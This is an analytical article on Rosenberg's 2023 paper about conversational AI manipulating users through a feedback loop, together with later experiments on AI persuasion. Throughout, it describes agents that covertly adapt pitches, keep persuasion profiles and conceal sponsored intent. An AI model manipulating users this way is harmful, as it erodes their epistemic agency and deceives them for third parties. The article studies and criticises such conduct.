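# Louis Rosenberg's 2023 paper on the AI manipulation problem and epistemic agency

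## The paper, its venue and how it has been cited

*The Manipulation Problem: Conversational AI as a Threat to Epistemic Agency* (2023) is a five-page position paper by the American engineer Louis Rosenberg. It concerns conversational agents, which are AI systems that hold a dialogue with a person through text, voice or an animated figure. Rosenberg expects some of these agents to have an influence objective, something the party behind the agent wants the user to believe, buy, do or reveal. Such an agent would try to influence the user, sense the reaction, adjust its tactics and try again until it succeeded. He calls this risk the AI manipulation problem and asks policymakers to ban agents from using people's reactions in this way. The paper reports no experiment, so its claims about how such agents affect people are arguments and forecasts.

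Rosenberg earned a doctorate in mechanical engineering at Stanford in 1994 and built one of the first augmented-reality systems at a US Air Force laboratory. According to *Louis Rosenberg*, a company profile from Unanimous AI, the companies he has started include Immersion, which made virtual-reality simulators for medical schools, and Outland Research, an augmented-reality developer that Google bought in 2011. He founded Unanimous AI in 2014 and still heads it.

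Rosenberg's background in engineering and virtual reality shows in the paper. It models persuasion as a feedback loop, the standard tool of control engineers. He worries most about the virtual spokesperson, a conversational agent with a realistic face and voice that speaks for a third party such as an advertiser, and this idea draws heavily on virtual reality. The paper cites a patent application on conversational advertising that Rosenberg filed in 2005, so he had worked on the idea as an inventor some eighteen years before he warned the public about it. Readers can take this as a credential, but it is also a reason for some caution, because inventors tend to believe that their ideas work.

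### Epistemic agency and democracy

Rosenberg uses "epistemic agency" to mean a person's control over their own beliefs, a definition he takes from the philosophers Hanna Gunn and Michael Lynch (2021). The paper links the loss of this control to the health of democracy. Rosenberg explains the link at greater length in a companion paper, *The Metaverse as an AI-mediated Tool of Targeted Persuasion* (2023), which applies the same model to virtual worlds.

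The argument starts from two conditions for a working democracy. Citizens must know the basics about public questions, and they must be able to reflect on politics and form beliefs "without excessive outside influence". Rosenberg credits the second condition to the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. When people lack control over their beliefs, the political establishment can easily spread misinformation and propaganda, and the resulting distorted beliefs help support authoritarian rule. Coeckelbergh (2025) has since connected epistemic agency with morality as well, arguing in *Social Epistemology* that what people believe shapes how they act towards others.

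Rosenberg argues that regulators treated social media as more of the same after print, radio and television, and overlooked that the platforms could track their users, profile them and target them in groups. He fears that regulators will make the same mistake with media that respond to a person in real time. As evidence of the damage from social media, he cites a Pew Research poll in which 64% of Americans thought it had a mostly negative effect on the country. The poll measures opinion and doesn't show that anyone lost control over a belief, or that targeting was the cause.

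A harder problem is that the definition doesn't clearly separate the virtual spokesperson from a friend. A friend's good argument also changes what a person believes, but nobody would say that the friend had taken away her epistemic agency. The companion paper relies on the word "excessive" to distinguish the two cases, and Rosenberg leaves it undefined.

*Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how governments, companies and other actors manipulate people online, draws a sharper line between persuasion and manipulation, using a distinction from earlier work. Persuasion gives a person reasons or information and leaves her an informed choice, while manipulation often works by deceiving her or shaping her decision without her awareness. By that test, an agent that hides its sponsor is probably manipulating, but one that names its sponsor and gives true reasons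 might only be persuading, even if it changes its pitch with every reply. Rosenberg's abstract does include the covert element, since he writes of consumers who "unwittingly" talk to predatory agents. But his feedback loop applies to open sales agents as well as hidden ones, and his definition doesn't settle whether responsiveness is wrong in itself or only when someone conceals it.

### The moment of writing

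Rosenberg wrote the paper in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and as Google was about to release Bard, a chatbot built on its conversational model LaMDA. He thought many users felt safe with such systems because they worked mainly through text, and he expected that to change once companies added real-time voice and photorealistic faces. He was therefore warning about products that were still to come, though most of their components already existed.

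In an article of 16 February 2023 for the online magazine Big Think, Rosenberg described an incident that seemed to him to show the danger already. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, had early access to Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. The chatbot wrote that it loved him and kept to the subject for much of an hour. When Roose replied that he was married, it produced counterarguments. Rosenberg guessed that the model was imitating romance novels in its training data, and concluded that manipulation could happen without anyone intending it.

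The anecdote supports a weaker claim. Roose found the exchange frightening, closed his browser and slept badly. The chatbot persisted and answered objections, two elements of what Rosenberg describes, but it did not persuade Roose of anything.

### A workshop paper

Rosenberg wrote the paper for GenAICHI 2023, a workshop on generative AI at CHI, the main international conference on human-computer interaction. According to the workshop's own page, GenAICHI (2023), it took place online on 28 April 2023. Authors could submit up to four pages, excluding references, by 23 February, and the organisers gave their decisions on 9 March.

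The programme had room for 22 talks, most of them in five-minute slots. The organisers accepted eight more papers without presentation, including Rosenberg's, which therefore also missed the discussion that followed the talks. They give no reason for the division, so it would be unfair to read it as a verdict on quality. The paper's subject may have been a factor. Although the call for papers invited work on "misuses and abuses", most of the talks concerned generative AI as a partner in art, design, writing and office work, and a paper on predatory advertising agents was an odd fit. Rosenberg posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 19 June 2023 and has not revised it there.

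A workshop paper differs considerably from a paper in the main CHI proceedings. Several referees review each main-conference submission in full, authors commonly have to revise, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society behind CHI, publishes the accepted papers as a permanent scholarly record. Workshop organisers choose short pieces to start a discussion, and authors are usually free to publish a longer version elsewhere later. GenAICHI let authors decide whether to make their papers public.

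Someone who skims a citation could easily mistake this five-page workshop discussion piece for a refereed conference paper. The ACM reference line printed on the paper gives the location as Hamburg, where the main conference met, but a footnote on the same paper describes the workshop as virtual. Rosenberg's own publication list, *Academic papers*, names the workshop but also gives the ACM and Hamburg.

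None of this affects whether the argument is good, but it does limit what other authors can cite the paper for. They can cite it to show that Rosenberg proposed the idea in 2023, but not as evidence that researchers found conversational agents to be manipulative in this way, because it reports no measurements.

### Where the name comes from

The abstract says the risk is "sometimes referred to as" the AI manipulation problem, which suggests the term was already in circulation, but both sources Rosenberg cites for the name are his own. Of the paper's 25 references, 8 are to his own work.

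One of the two is an article for the technology site VentureBeat, *The profound danger of conversational AI* (2023), dated 4 February. In it, Rosenberg writes that researchers often worry about the "control problem", the possibility that people lose control over an artificial superintelligence that pursues its own goals. His own concern is that people will use existing AI to control other people, and he coins the name "Manipulation Problem" to mark the contrast. Twelve days later, in Big Think, he writes "I refer to this emerging risk as the AI manipulation problem". A third article, for the financial weekly *Barron's*, came out on 23 February, the day of the workshop's deadline. The workshop paper uses the phrase "sometimes referred to" when it introduces the name, though Rosenberg had coined it only about three weeks before the deadline.

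Much of the paper's wording also comes from these articles. In the Big Think piece, virtual spokespeople convince users to buy particular products, believe particular pieces of misinformation or reveal their bank accounts. The abstract has nearly the same list, with "sensitive personal data" in place of the bank accounts. Both also date the change in the technology to the previous eighteen months.

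The idea predates the term "AI manipulation problem". In the VentureBeat article, Rosenberg says he had followed the danger for almost two decades, which fits the 2005 patent application. In 2016 he published an essay on AI and the manipulation of humanity in the magazine *Futurism*, which he lists in *Writings* with his 2023 press articles. The more immediate source is a series of 2022 papers on the metaverse, the network of virtual and augmented worlds that technology companies were then promising. They include "Regulation of the Metaverse: A Roadmap", "Marketing in the Metaverse and the Need for Consumer Protections" and "The Metaverse: From Marketing to Mind Control", which appeared in a marketing magazine that October. Their titles refer to advertising and regulation in immersive worlds and do not mention chatbots.

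"The Metaverse and Conversational AI as a Threat Vector for Targeted Influence" was a 2023 conference paper. The title of the later workshop paper drops the metaverse and focuses on the conversational agent. The reason for the shift was large language models, which Rosenberg credits in the VentureBeat article with suddenly making natural conversation between software and a targeted user a workable means of persuasion. His argument no longer depended on a headset full of sensors, although his articles from that month still mention webcams that read faces and pupils.

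The name "AI manipulation problem" was Rosenberg's own proposal when the paper appeared, so "sometimes referred to as" overstates how widely researchers used it. Self-citation is normal in a short paper on a new subject, though, and the contrast with the control problem is useful.

### The citation record

Rosenberg has kept using the term. In July 2023 he wrote "Call it the AI Manipulation Problem" in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank (CEPA's *Worried About AI Consider Computers That Converse*). He uses it again in XR Guild's *Conversational Agents*, a text for people who work in virtual and augmented reality. In *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) he describes it as a "formalization" of the risks that conversational agents pose. The term also has a three-page entry in the *Elgar Concise Encyclopedia of Artificial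 Intelligence and the Law* (2025), but Rosenberg wrote that entry himself, so it is weaker evidence than usual that the field has adopted the term.

Other authors appear to have made little use of the paper. The survey by Musulan and colleagues, who work mostly at the Mila institute and universities in Montreal, cites it in a section on what more advanced AI could add to online manipulation. They refer to Rosenberg's analysis of "real-time adaptive influence", a phrase from his abstract, and suggest that systems at or beyond the level of human intelligence could use such methods to threaten "human epistemic agency" on a new scale.

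Musulan and colleagues cite Rosenberg's paper as a general reference for the risk of AI persuasion. The passage doesn't include the definition from Gunn and Lynch, the feedback loop or the name "AI manipulation problem". Musulan and colleagues rely on other authors for their account of manipulation, including Carroll and colleagues, who in 2023 analysed manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentives, intent, harm and covertness.

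They also write that Rosenberg "provides evidence" for the trajectory they describe, but the sentence they draw on is a prediction about virtual spokespeople, and his paper has no data to support it. The error is small, but if later papers repeat it, a forecast can come to be cited as a finding.

Other researchers might pass the paper over for several reasons. The definition of epistemic agency is available directly from Gunn and Lynch, and Rosenberg presents the feedback model in several papers, some of them longer. Researchers who need evidence that conversational agents change minds have to look elsewhere for an experiment.

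## How the feedback loop is supposed to work

Rosenberg describes the AI manipulation problem in four steps: influence, sense, adjust and repeat. He acknowledges that they sound abstract, but says people usually just call them a conversation. A salesperson follows much the same steps when a customer hesitates.

The four steps describe what engineers call feedback control, which Rosenberg explains with a thermostat. A homeowner sets a temperature, and a thermometer measures the actual one. The thermostat compares the two and turns the heat up if the house is too cold or down if it is too warm. Then the thermometer measures again. Each part has a counterpart in a conversation with an AI agent.

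| Part of the loop | In a heated house | In a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Reference signal | The temperature the owner wants | The influence objective of a sponsor or a state |
| System | The house | The user |
| Sensor | The thermometer | Software that interprets the user's words, and perhaps voice, face, eye movements and pupils |
| Controller | The thermostat | The AI agent |
| Action | More or less heat | The next argument, question or change of tone |

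The feedback loop depends on adaptation, which means the agent changes its message during the conversation in response to the person's reactions. A television advert has no feedback loop because it runs the same way however the viewer reacts. Personalisation alone doesn't create one either, because it only fits the message to what a company knows about a person before the conversation starts. Rosenberg expects platforms to combine personalisation with adaptation. They would use a person's hobbies and values to draw her into talking, then try to overcome her objections as she voices them.

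Engineers value feedback because it works even with little information about the system being controlled. *Feedback control systems*, a set of lecture notes on Stanford's website, gives the example of a heater whose surroundings turn out 5°F colder than planned. Feedback reduces the resulting temperature shortfall from 5°F to less than half a degree, without the controller having to identify the cause. By analogy, an agent could start with a poor profile of a user and still get close to its objective, as long as her reactions showed how far off it was.

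Rosenberg also describes a slower loop that runs across conversations. The platform stores which arguments worked on each user, and so learns whether facts, emotional appeals or appeals to their insecurities persuade them best. In his article for CEPA, he calls these records "persuasion profiles". Unlike the fast loop, which changes the agent's next sentence, the slow loop changes the controller itself, so the user would face a better-prepared agent in each new conversation.

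### A car sale in three turns

The paper has no equations, but writing the loop in standard notation helps to show where it could fail. Let *r* be the target, *w* the user's real willingness to buy and *ŵ* the agent's estimate of it. The error is

*e* = *r* − *ŵ*

and the agent chooses its next message to make *e* smaller. It never observes *w*.

Suppose a carmaker puts a virtual spokesperson on its website, and a visitor called Nora is looking for a family car. Her willingness to buy runs from 0 (never) to 1 (certain), and the target is 0.9. The numbers are invented for illustration.

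| Turn | What the agent does | How Nora reacts | Real *w* | Estimate *ŵ* | Error *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Reads her profile | | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1 | Describes the crash-test rating | Shows interest, but worries about the price | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | Offers monthly instalments | Smiles and says that sounds reasonable | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Offers to reserve a car today | Says she has to go | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

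The first turn goes as Rosenberg predicts. Nora names her objection and the agent addresses it. In the second turn, she suspects that the instalments hide a high total price but smiles out of politeness. The software classifies the smile as agreement and estimates the remaining gap at 0.10 when it is actually 0.50, so the agent stops persuading and tries to close the sale. Nora is already leaving by the time the estimate is roughly right again.

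A feedback loop drives the *measured* value towards the target. If the sensor is wrong, the real value can end up far from the target, just as a heating system whose thermometer sits in direct sunlight leaves the rest of the house cold. An agent could guard against this by asking Nora what still bothers her, as good salespeople do, but she might give a polite answer to that question too, rather than a true one.

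The thermostat also has an easier job, because heat reliably raises the temperature. An error of 0.45 measures how far the agent has to go, but the agent can't work out from it which argument would get it there. That information came from Nora's remark about the price. Rosenberg's model therefore depends heavily on the language model's ability to understand *why* someone is resisting, which the control diagram leaves out.

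In *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (2026), Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego built a loop of this kind in software. They simulated 60,425 visits to a retirement-planning website, where a chatbot tried to get each visitor to contact a financial advisor. A second language model played the visitors. The controller compared a visitor's resistance with a target, and a separate component chose among four approaches, including a direct pitch and figures on compound interest. The researchers counted a visit as a success only if the visitor chose the advisor and her resistance had fallen below a threshold, to screen out polite agreement. The full system succeeded in 78.1% of visits, compared with 46.1% for a chatbot using written instructions alone.

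This result is weak evidence about persuading people, because the controller also limited which resistance scores the simulated visitor could report. Once her resistance had started to fall, she couldn't report a rise on the next turn. This restriction could make the loop look more effective than it was. Liss and colleagues stress that a real visitor reports no score, and that inferring one from her language is much harder. Even in the simulation, the loop succeeded with bereaved visitors less often than the plain chatbot did (65.6% against 90.1%). The researchers attribute this to pushing persuasion where empathy would have been enough.

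### Objections that Rosenberg anticipates

Rosenberg answers the objection that text chatbots are harmless only by saying that voices and realistic faces are on their way. This concedes more than he needs to, because all four steps work in text and a camera only adds another sensor. Nora revealed her worry about the price in words, so a text chatbot would have detected it just as well.

Others point out that human salespeople already read emotions and adjust their tactics. Rosenberg answers that AI will be far more perceptive, since software can detect fleeting facial expressions and faint changes in skin colour that people miss. Even if he is right, this only makes the agent a better salesperson. The slower loop gives him a stronger answer, because a human seller forgets most customers, whereas a platform could record what works on each user and use it for every paying sponsor.

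The last objection is that AI will be worse at persuasion than people. Rosenberg expects companies to train their agents on sales tactics and psychology unless regulators stop them. He also cites DeepNash, a DeepMind system that learned to bluff human players in the board game Stratego and to sacrifice pieces for a later win. But Stratego has fixed rules and a clear winner, and DeepNash never had to change anyone's mind about anything outside the game. An experiment in which people debated GPT-4 is much more relevant evidence. Rosenberg cites it in *Conversational Agents And the Ethical Risks of Human Manipulation*, his later text for the XR Guild.

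### Tutors, doctors and manipulation

None of these replies addresses the most obvious problem, that the four steps also describe a good tutor. A tutor explains fractions, sees the pupil frown, tries a drawing instead and carries on until the pupil understands. A doctor may do the same with a patient who doesn't want to take her tablets. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a program that chooses the order of maths exercises. The program influences students' beliefs by design, and would be useless if it didn't.

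Carroll and colleagues consider whether training rewards the system for changing people (incentives), whether it reliably plans to do so (intent), whether people are unaware of how it tries to change them (covertness), and whether it harms them. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents to it, so the tutor's influence counts as persuasion. Nora's case is harder to classify because she knows that the agent is trying to sell her a car but may not know that it tracks her pupils or keeps a file on her. Carroll and colleagues leave open which kind of ignorance makes influence covert.

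In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) look instead at what the system tells people. They distinguish rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. On this view, the crash-test rating is fine, the instalment offer may be manipulation if it obscures the total price, and the feedback loop itself is neither persuasion nor manipulation. They admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, since a fitness coach may cite sound health research and shame a client about his body in the same session.

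The philosopher Michael Klenk's criterion fits Rosenberg's worry best. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) argues that manipulation can be open, since house buyers may know why the estate agent has baked cookies. He calls influence manipulative when it aims at an effect and the means weren't chosen out of a wish to reveal reasons to the other person. Nora's agent picks whatever shrinks the error, whether that is a true safety figure or a scare story, so even its honest arguments count as manipulative. The tutor isn't manipulative by this criterion, because the tutor chooses the drawing to show the pupil why the answer is right.

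As a practical test, Klenk suggests comparing what a system tells people with what it would have told them if it had aimed to reveal reasons. An agent with that aim would have given Nora the total price along with the instalments. He also sees a risk that his criterion would classify all generative AI as manipulative. The criterion also leaves unclear whether an agent is manipulative if it may use only true and relevant arguments but chooses among them by their effect. A careful company would probably build an agent this way.

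### Persuasion and control over belief

Rosenberg's title names a threat to epistemic agency, a person's control over her own beliefs. If the agent convinces Nora that this is the safest car in its class, has she lost control over that belief?

Coeckelbergh's *AI and Epistemic Agency* (2025) offers a way to answer this, because it counts revising beliefs as part of epistemic agency. His example is Claire, who grew up in a racist environment, learns that her belief in white superiority has no scientific basis and wants to drop it. She can still change her mind, but targeted propaganda and one-sided social media make it harder.

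By this standard, Nora can be persuaded and still control her beliefs, as long as she would change her mind again if she read a bad crash-test report next week. One sales conversation probably wouldn't prevent that. An agent that met every new doubt with a tailored answer for months might, so the slower loop looks like the greater threat to epistemic agency. The same loop could also help Claire, if the agent patiently answered her remaining doubts about human equality. Coeckelbergh writes mainly about social media, though, so applying his account to persuasive agents extends it.

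Rosenberg's best reply to the tutor example is to ask who sets the reference signal. The pupil wants to learn fractions and the patient wants to get well, but the carmaker chose the objective for Nora. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that tells someone to stand up because her vital signs suggest a health risk. This supports her interests, but the same prompt, using the same sensor, may be manipulative if it mainly serves an insurer's rules.

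Rosenberg (2026) moves towards this answer in *AIs Are Not Jobsian Bicycles of the Mind*. He asks whether the user, the agent or the company behind it is steering, and he would allow some closed-loop influence that users explicitly request, for instance in medicine and education. That amounts to accepting that the loop alone doesn't make the influence wrong.

One-sided knowledge makes the reply more persuasive. Nora can discount a sales pitch when she knows who is paying for it, but she can't make the same adjustment when the pitch uses reactions she doesn't know she is revealing. Unequal knowledge becomes dangerous when the better-informed side pursues an objective that the other person doesn't share. It isn't enough on its own to make influence manipulative, since a doctor also knows far more than her patient.

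### Later versions of the model

In the XR Guild text, Rosenberg writes that agents could cross "the line" from targeted influence to targeted manipulation, but he doesn't say where the line is. His example is an agent that spreads misinformation about a political candidate, speaking casually and emotionally to one user and formally to another. The agent works out whether a user's resistance is factual or emotional before it chooses a counterargument. This gives it a basis for deciding how to adjust its approach, which the error signal in the control diagram doesn't provide by itself.

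*AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* extends the loop to glasses that add computer-generated people and objects to the wearer's surroundings. In its example, a man sits in a coffeehouse, and the system places a simulated couple at the next table while he looks away. They chat about their new car. If he pays more attention when they mention the engine, they talk about performance, and if the car's sound system bores him, they stop discussing it. He never speaks to them and takes them for real customers.

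This is plainly manipulation, but mostly because the couple are fake. A recording of the same conversation would also deceive him, without any feedback. The example makes Rosenberg's case more vivid, but it doesn't show how the feedback loop makes the manipulation morally worse.

The chapter's list of seven asymmetries between agent and user is more useful. Three of them spell out the one-sided knowledge:

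- **Familiarity:** the agent has the user's personal data, and she knows nothing real about it.
- **Emotion:** it reads her feelings, while its own expressions are fabricated.
- **Continuity:** the platform remembers her across conversations, and she may think that she is meeting a different character each time.

The other four advantages concern ability and status. The agent can draw on more information than the user, has more training in persuasive strategy and may come to reason better. The user may also defer to it because she believes it is smarter. Human experts have some of these advantages too, so Rosenberg overstates the contrast in writing that the information gap has no direct equivalent between people. Continuity is the most distinctive of the seven, because a salesperson can't come back the next day as a stranger and still remember everything.

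Rosenberg has also broadened what he thinks is at stake, from epistemic agency in the 2023 paper to "human agency" in the XR Guild text and the chapter. The new term covers purchases and other actions as well as beliefs, so he no longer has to show that a persuaded person has lost control over what she believes. But he doesn't define it, whereas he took a definition of epistemic agency from Gunn and Lynch.

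## What experiments show about the paper's claims

Rosenberg makes five predictions that experiments can test. He expects AI agents to persuade better than people, and to do so by adapting to each user's reactions. He also expects personal data and the ability to read faces and voices to make them more effective, and he thinks most users wouldn't realise what was going on. Later experiments support his predictions about how well AI persuades and how little users notice, but they give much less support to his explanation of why it works.

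### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can out-persuade people. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, and registered their plans before collecting data. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or a leading AI model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and participants weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

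| Persuader | Preparation and incentives | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice, £140 an hour | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice, prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues, about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
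| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. The researchers also estimated the effect of each of the 318 human persuaders separately, and no estimate was reliably higher than the AI's.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

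This answers the objection that AI will be worse than people at persuasion, at least in text. It is also far better evidence than DeepNash's success at a board game. But Rosenberg compares AI agents with salespeople, and Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test any. Their persuaders were also all strangers to the participants, so a friend or a family doctor might do better.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new donation. A single conversation therefore doesn't seem to take away much of a person's control over her beliefs for long. Rosenberg worries more about agents that talk to the same person repeatedly, and the experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated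 conversations accumulate.

### Whether adaptation does the work

Rosenberg attributes the agent's power to its feedback loop. One condition in an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues bears directly on this claim. They limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, about 55 words a message after a 92-second wait. Normally it wrote 294 words almost at once. With these limits, its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

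The slower AI could still read and respond to every reply, and its conversations ran for as many turns as before, but it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. Across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

So the AI didn't beat the debaters by reading people better than they did. This doesn't show that adaptation is useless, because the debaters were adapting too. Even the slowed-down AI moved people by nearly 10 points, and some of that may well have come from answering their objections.

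To measure what adaptation contributes, researchers need to compare conversation with a form of persuasion that can't adapt, most obviously a fixed text. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK, some of whom read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, a difference of about three points in each case.

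This is weaker evidence for the feedback loop than it first appears. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average, so participants saw many more arguments than the readers of a short text did, spent longer on the subject, and wrote down their own views. Any of these differences could explain the result without the AI adapting to participants' reactions. A better test would show each participant the messages an AI had written for someone else with the same starting opinion. If the real conversation still did better, adaptation would be the likely reason, although some participants would probably notice that the replies didn't quite fit.

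In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear advantage for conversation over a single message. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on schools with 1,819. GPT-4 wrote some participants a single message, either generic or tailored to their background and beliefs. With others, it either argued its case over six turns or conducted a "motivational interview", a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for changing. The treatments generally moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points, and the interview was often the weakest. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about two points, but their conversations lasted a few minutes at most, which may explain why the experiments missed a benefit that appeared in longer conversations.

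The interview's poor result is a problem for Rosenberg's argument because, of the methods tested, it depends most on listening. In the 2025 UK experiments, models that used deep canvassing, a technique built on asking about people's experiences, were also less persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than those given the simple instruction.

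Another part of the same study comes closest to Rosenberg's loop. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict, from the dialogue so far, how much a reply would change the participant's mind. At every turn, the persuader generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. But the system used only text and received no feedback during the conversation on whether its predictions were right.

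The method added 2.3 points for two open-source models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. The open-source models made 1.15 extra factual claims per conversation, and elsewhere in the study each extra claim went with about 0.3 points of persuasion, which suggests that the extra claims explain only about a third of a point of the larger gain. The rest could come from adapting to each person or from the second model picking replies that would have persuaded almost anyone, and the experiment can't separate the two.

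Other experiments show that part of the effect comes from users' beliefs about whom they are talking to. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many saw little point in arguing because they thought an AI couldn't really hold an opinion or change it. In Rosenberg's model, the agent uses objections to improve its pitch, but in these studies the participants who objected less changed their minds more.

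Rosenberg's later work comes closer to what the experiments found. In *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, he warns that an agent could create an illusion of expertise with an "overwhelming barrage of factual information" that the listener can't check in time. This tactic doesn't require a feedback loop, and the 2023 paper doesn't make this argument.

AI persuasion may still threaten epistemic agency even when the agent isn't watching a person's reactions. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. The 2025 study found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Someone who changes her mind because of twenty claims she had no time to check has lost some control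 over that belief.

### Personal data

The best-known evidence for personalisation is the debate experiment that Rosenberg cites in his text for the XR Guild. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 820 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. In some debates, one side received the opponent's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

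In the main result, GPT-4 with the personal data raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.7% compared with a human opponent. Without the data, the increase was 21.3%, which could easily have been chance. The published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), has 900 participants and gives almost the same main figure, 81.2%. An 81.7% increase in the odds would raise a 40% chance of agreeing more to about 55%, not 73%.

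Both figures compare an AI with a person, so isolating the effect of personal data requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. The two figures imply that the data raised the odds by about 50%, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Human debaters did no better when they received the same information.

The much larger 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues found a far smaller effect from personalisation, which added 0.43 points on average and no more than one point in any version. The study tried giving models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and also trained models on data that included demographic and political details. Argyle and colleagues found that their tailored message did about as well as the generic one. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the research, also reports mixed results and suggests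 asking which kind of personalisation works best, and by how much, instead of whether it works at all.

The disagreement may arise because Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. That left little room for facts, so choosing an argument that suited the opponent may have mattered more. If so, personal data would be most useful where messages have to be short, as they often are in speech.

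These experiments gave the AI a description of each person, whereas Rosenberg expects platforms to keep a persuasion profile, a record of what has already worked on that person. Such a record might be much more useful than knowing someone's age and how they vote, so the weak results for demographic profiles aren't evidence against its usefulness.

### Reading faces and voices

The paper cites two studies to show that software can perceive emotions that people miss. In the first, Li and colleagues tested software on micro-expressions, which are brief, involuntary movements of the face. The software was better than people at naming an expression in a clip already known to contain one, but only about as good as people when it also had to find the expression in a longer video. The second, by Benitez-Quiroz and colleagues, concerns changes in facial colour caused by blood flow. It found that people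 can recognise emotions from these colours, so it is weak support for the claim that machines see what human salespeople can't. Neither study tested whether reading emotions helps anyone persuade.

Psychologists also disagree about how much facial expressions reveal about emotion. In a 2019 review, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that people express the same emotion in different ways, and that the same expression can accompany different emotions. In a 2021 study of six million online videos, Alan Cowen and colleagues found that certain expressions tend to occur in similar situations around the world. Both can be right, since a tendency across millions of videos is of limited help in interpreting a single smile like Nora's.

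Even in text, software can gauge people's reactions only moderately well. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice about money, health, relationships and similar matters, and measured their beliefs before and afterwards. They then asked language models to predict how far each person's belief had moved. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of between 0.3 and 0.5, so the predictions captured at most a quarter of the variation between people. Some models regularly overestimated the change and others underestimated it. A feedback loop that relied on such inaccurate predictions would often go wrong.

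All the AI persuaders described here worked through text, so none of these experiments tests an agent that adjusts to a person's face or voice. Research on other kinds of video persuasion gives some reason to doubt that this ability would make an agent much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues point to recent studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and in which attentive, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. But these studies did not test agents that read emotions from signals such as pupil size, so Rosenberg's claim about emotion reading remains a forecast.

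### Whether users notice

The evidence that users miss commercial influence is much better. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book to receive, using either a conventional search engine or an AI agent. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Of the people using the search engine, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, barely more than the 20% expected by chance, compared with 61.2% of those using persuasive AI agents. Most participants failed to detect the promotion, and when the researchers told the model to conceal its intent, detection accuracy fell below 10%. Adding a "Sponsored" label didn't significantly reduce the effect.

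This is close to what Rosenberg predicted, but it doesn't show that a feedback loop was responsible. An agent that recommends books can steer a reader simply by mentioning some books first and describing them more warmly.

In a smaller experiment with 179 people, described in *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) put personalised advertisements into a chatbot's answers. Participants struggled to spot the advertisements and rated answers higher when they contained unlabelled ones. Once participants learned about the advertisements, they called them manipulative and intrusive, which suggests that they hadn't tacitly accepted advertising in exchange for a free service. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) adds that a model might steer people without anyone intending it, if its training data covered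 some products much more than others.

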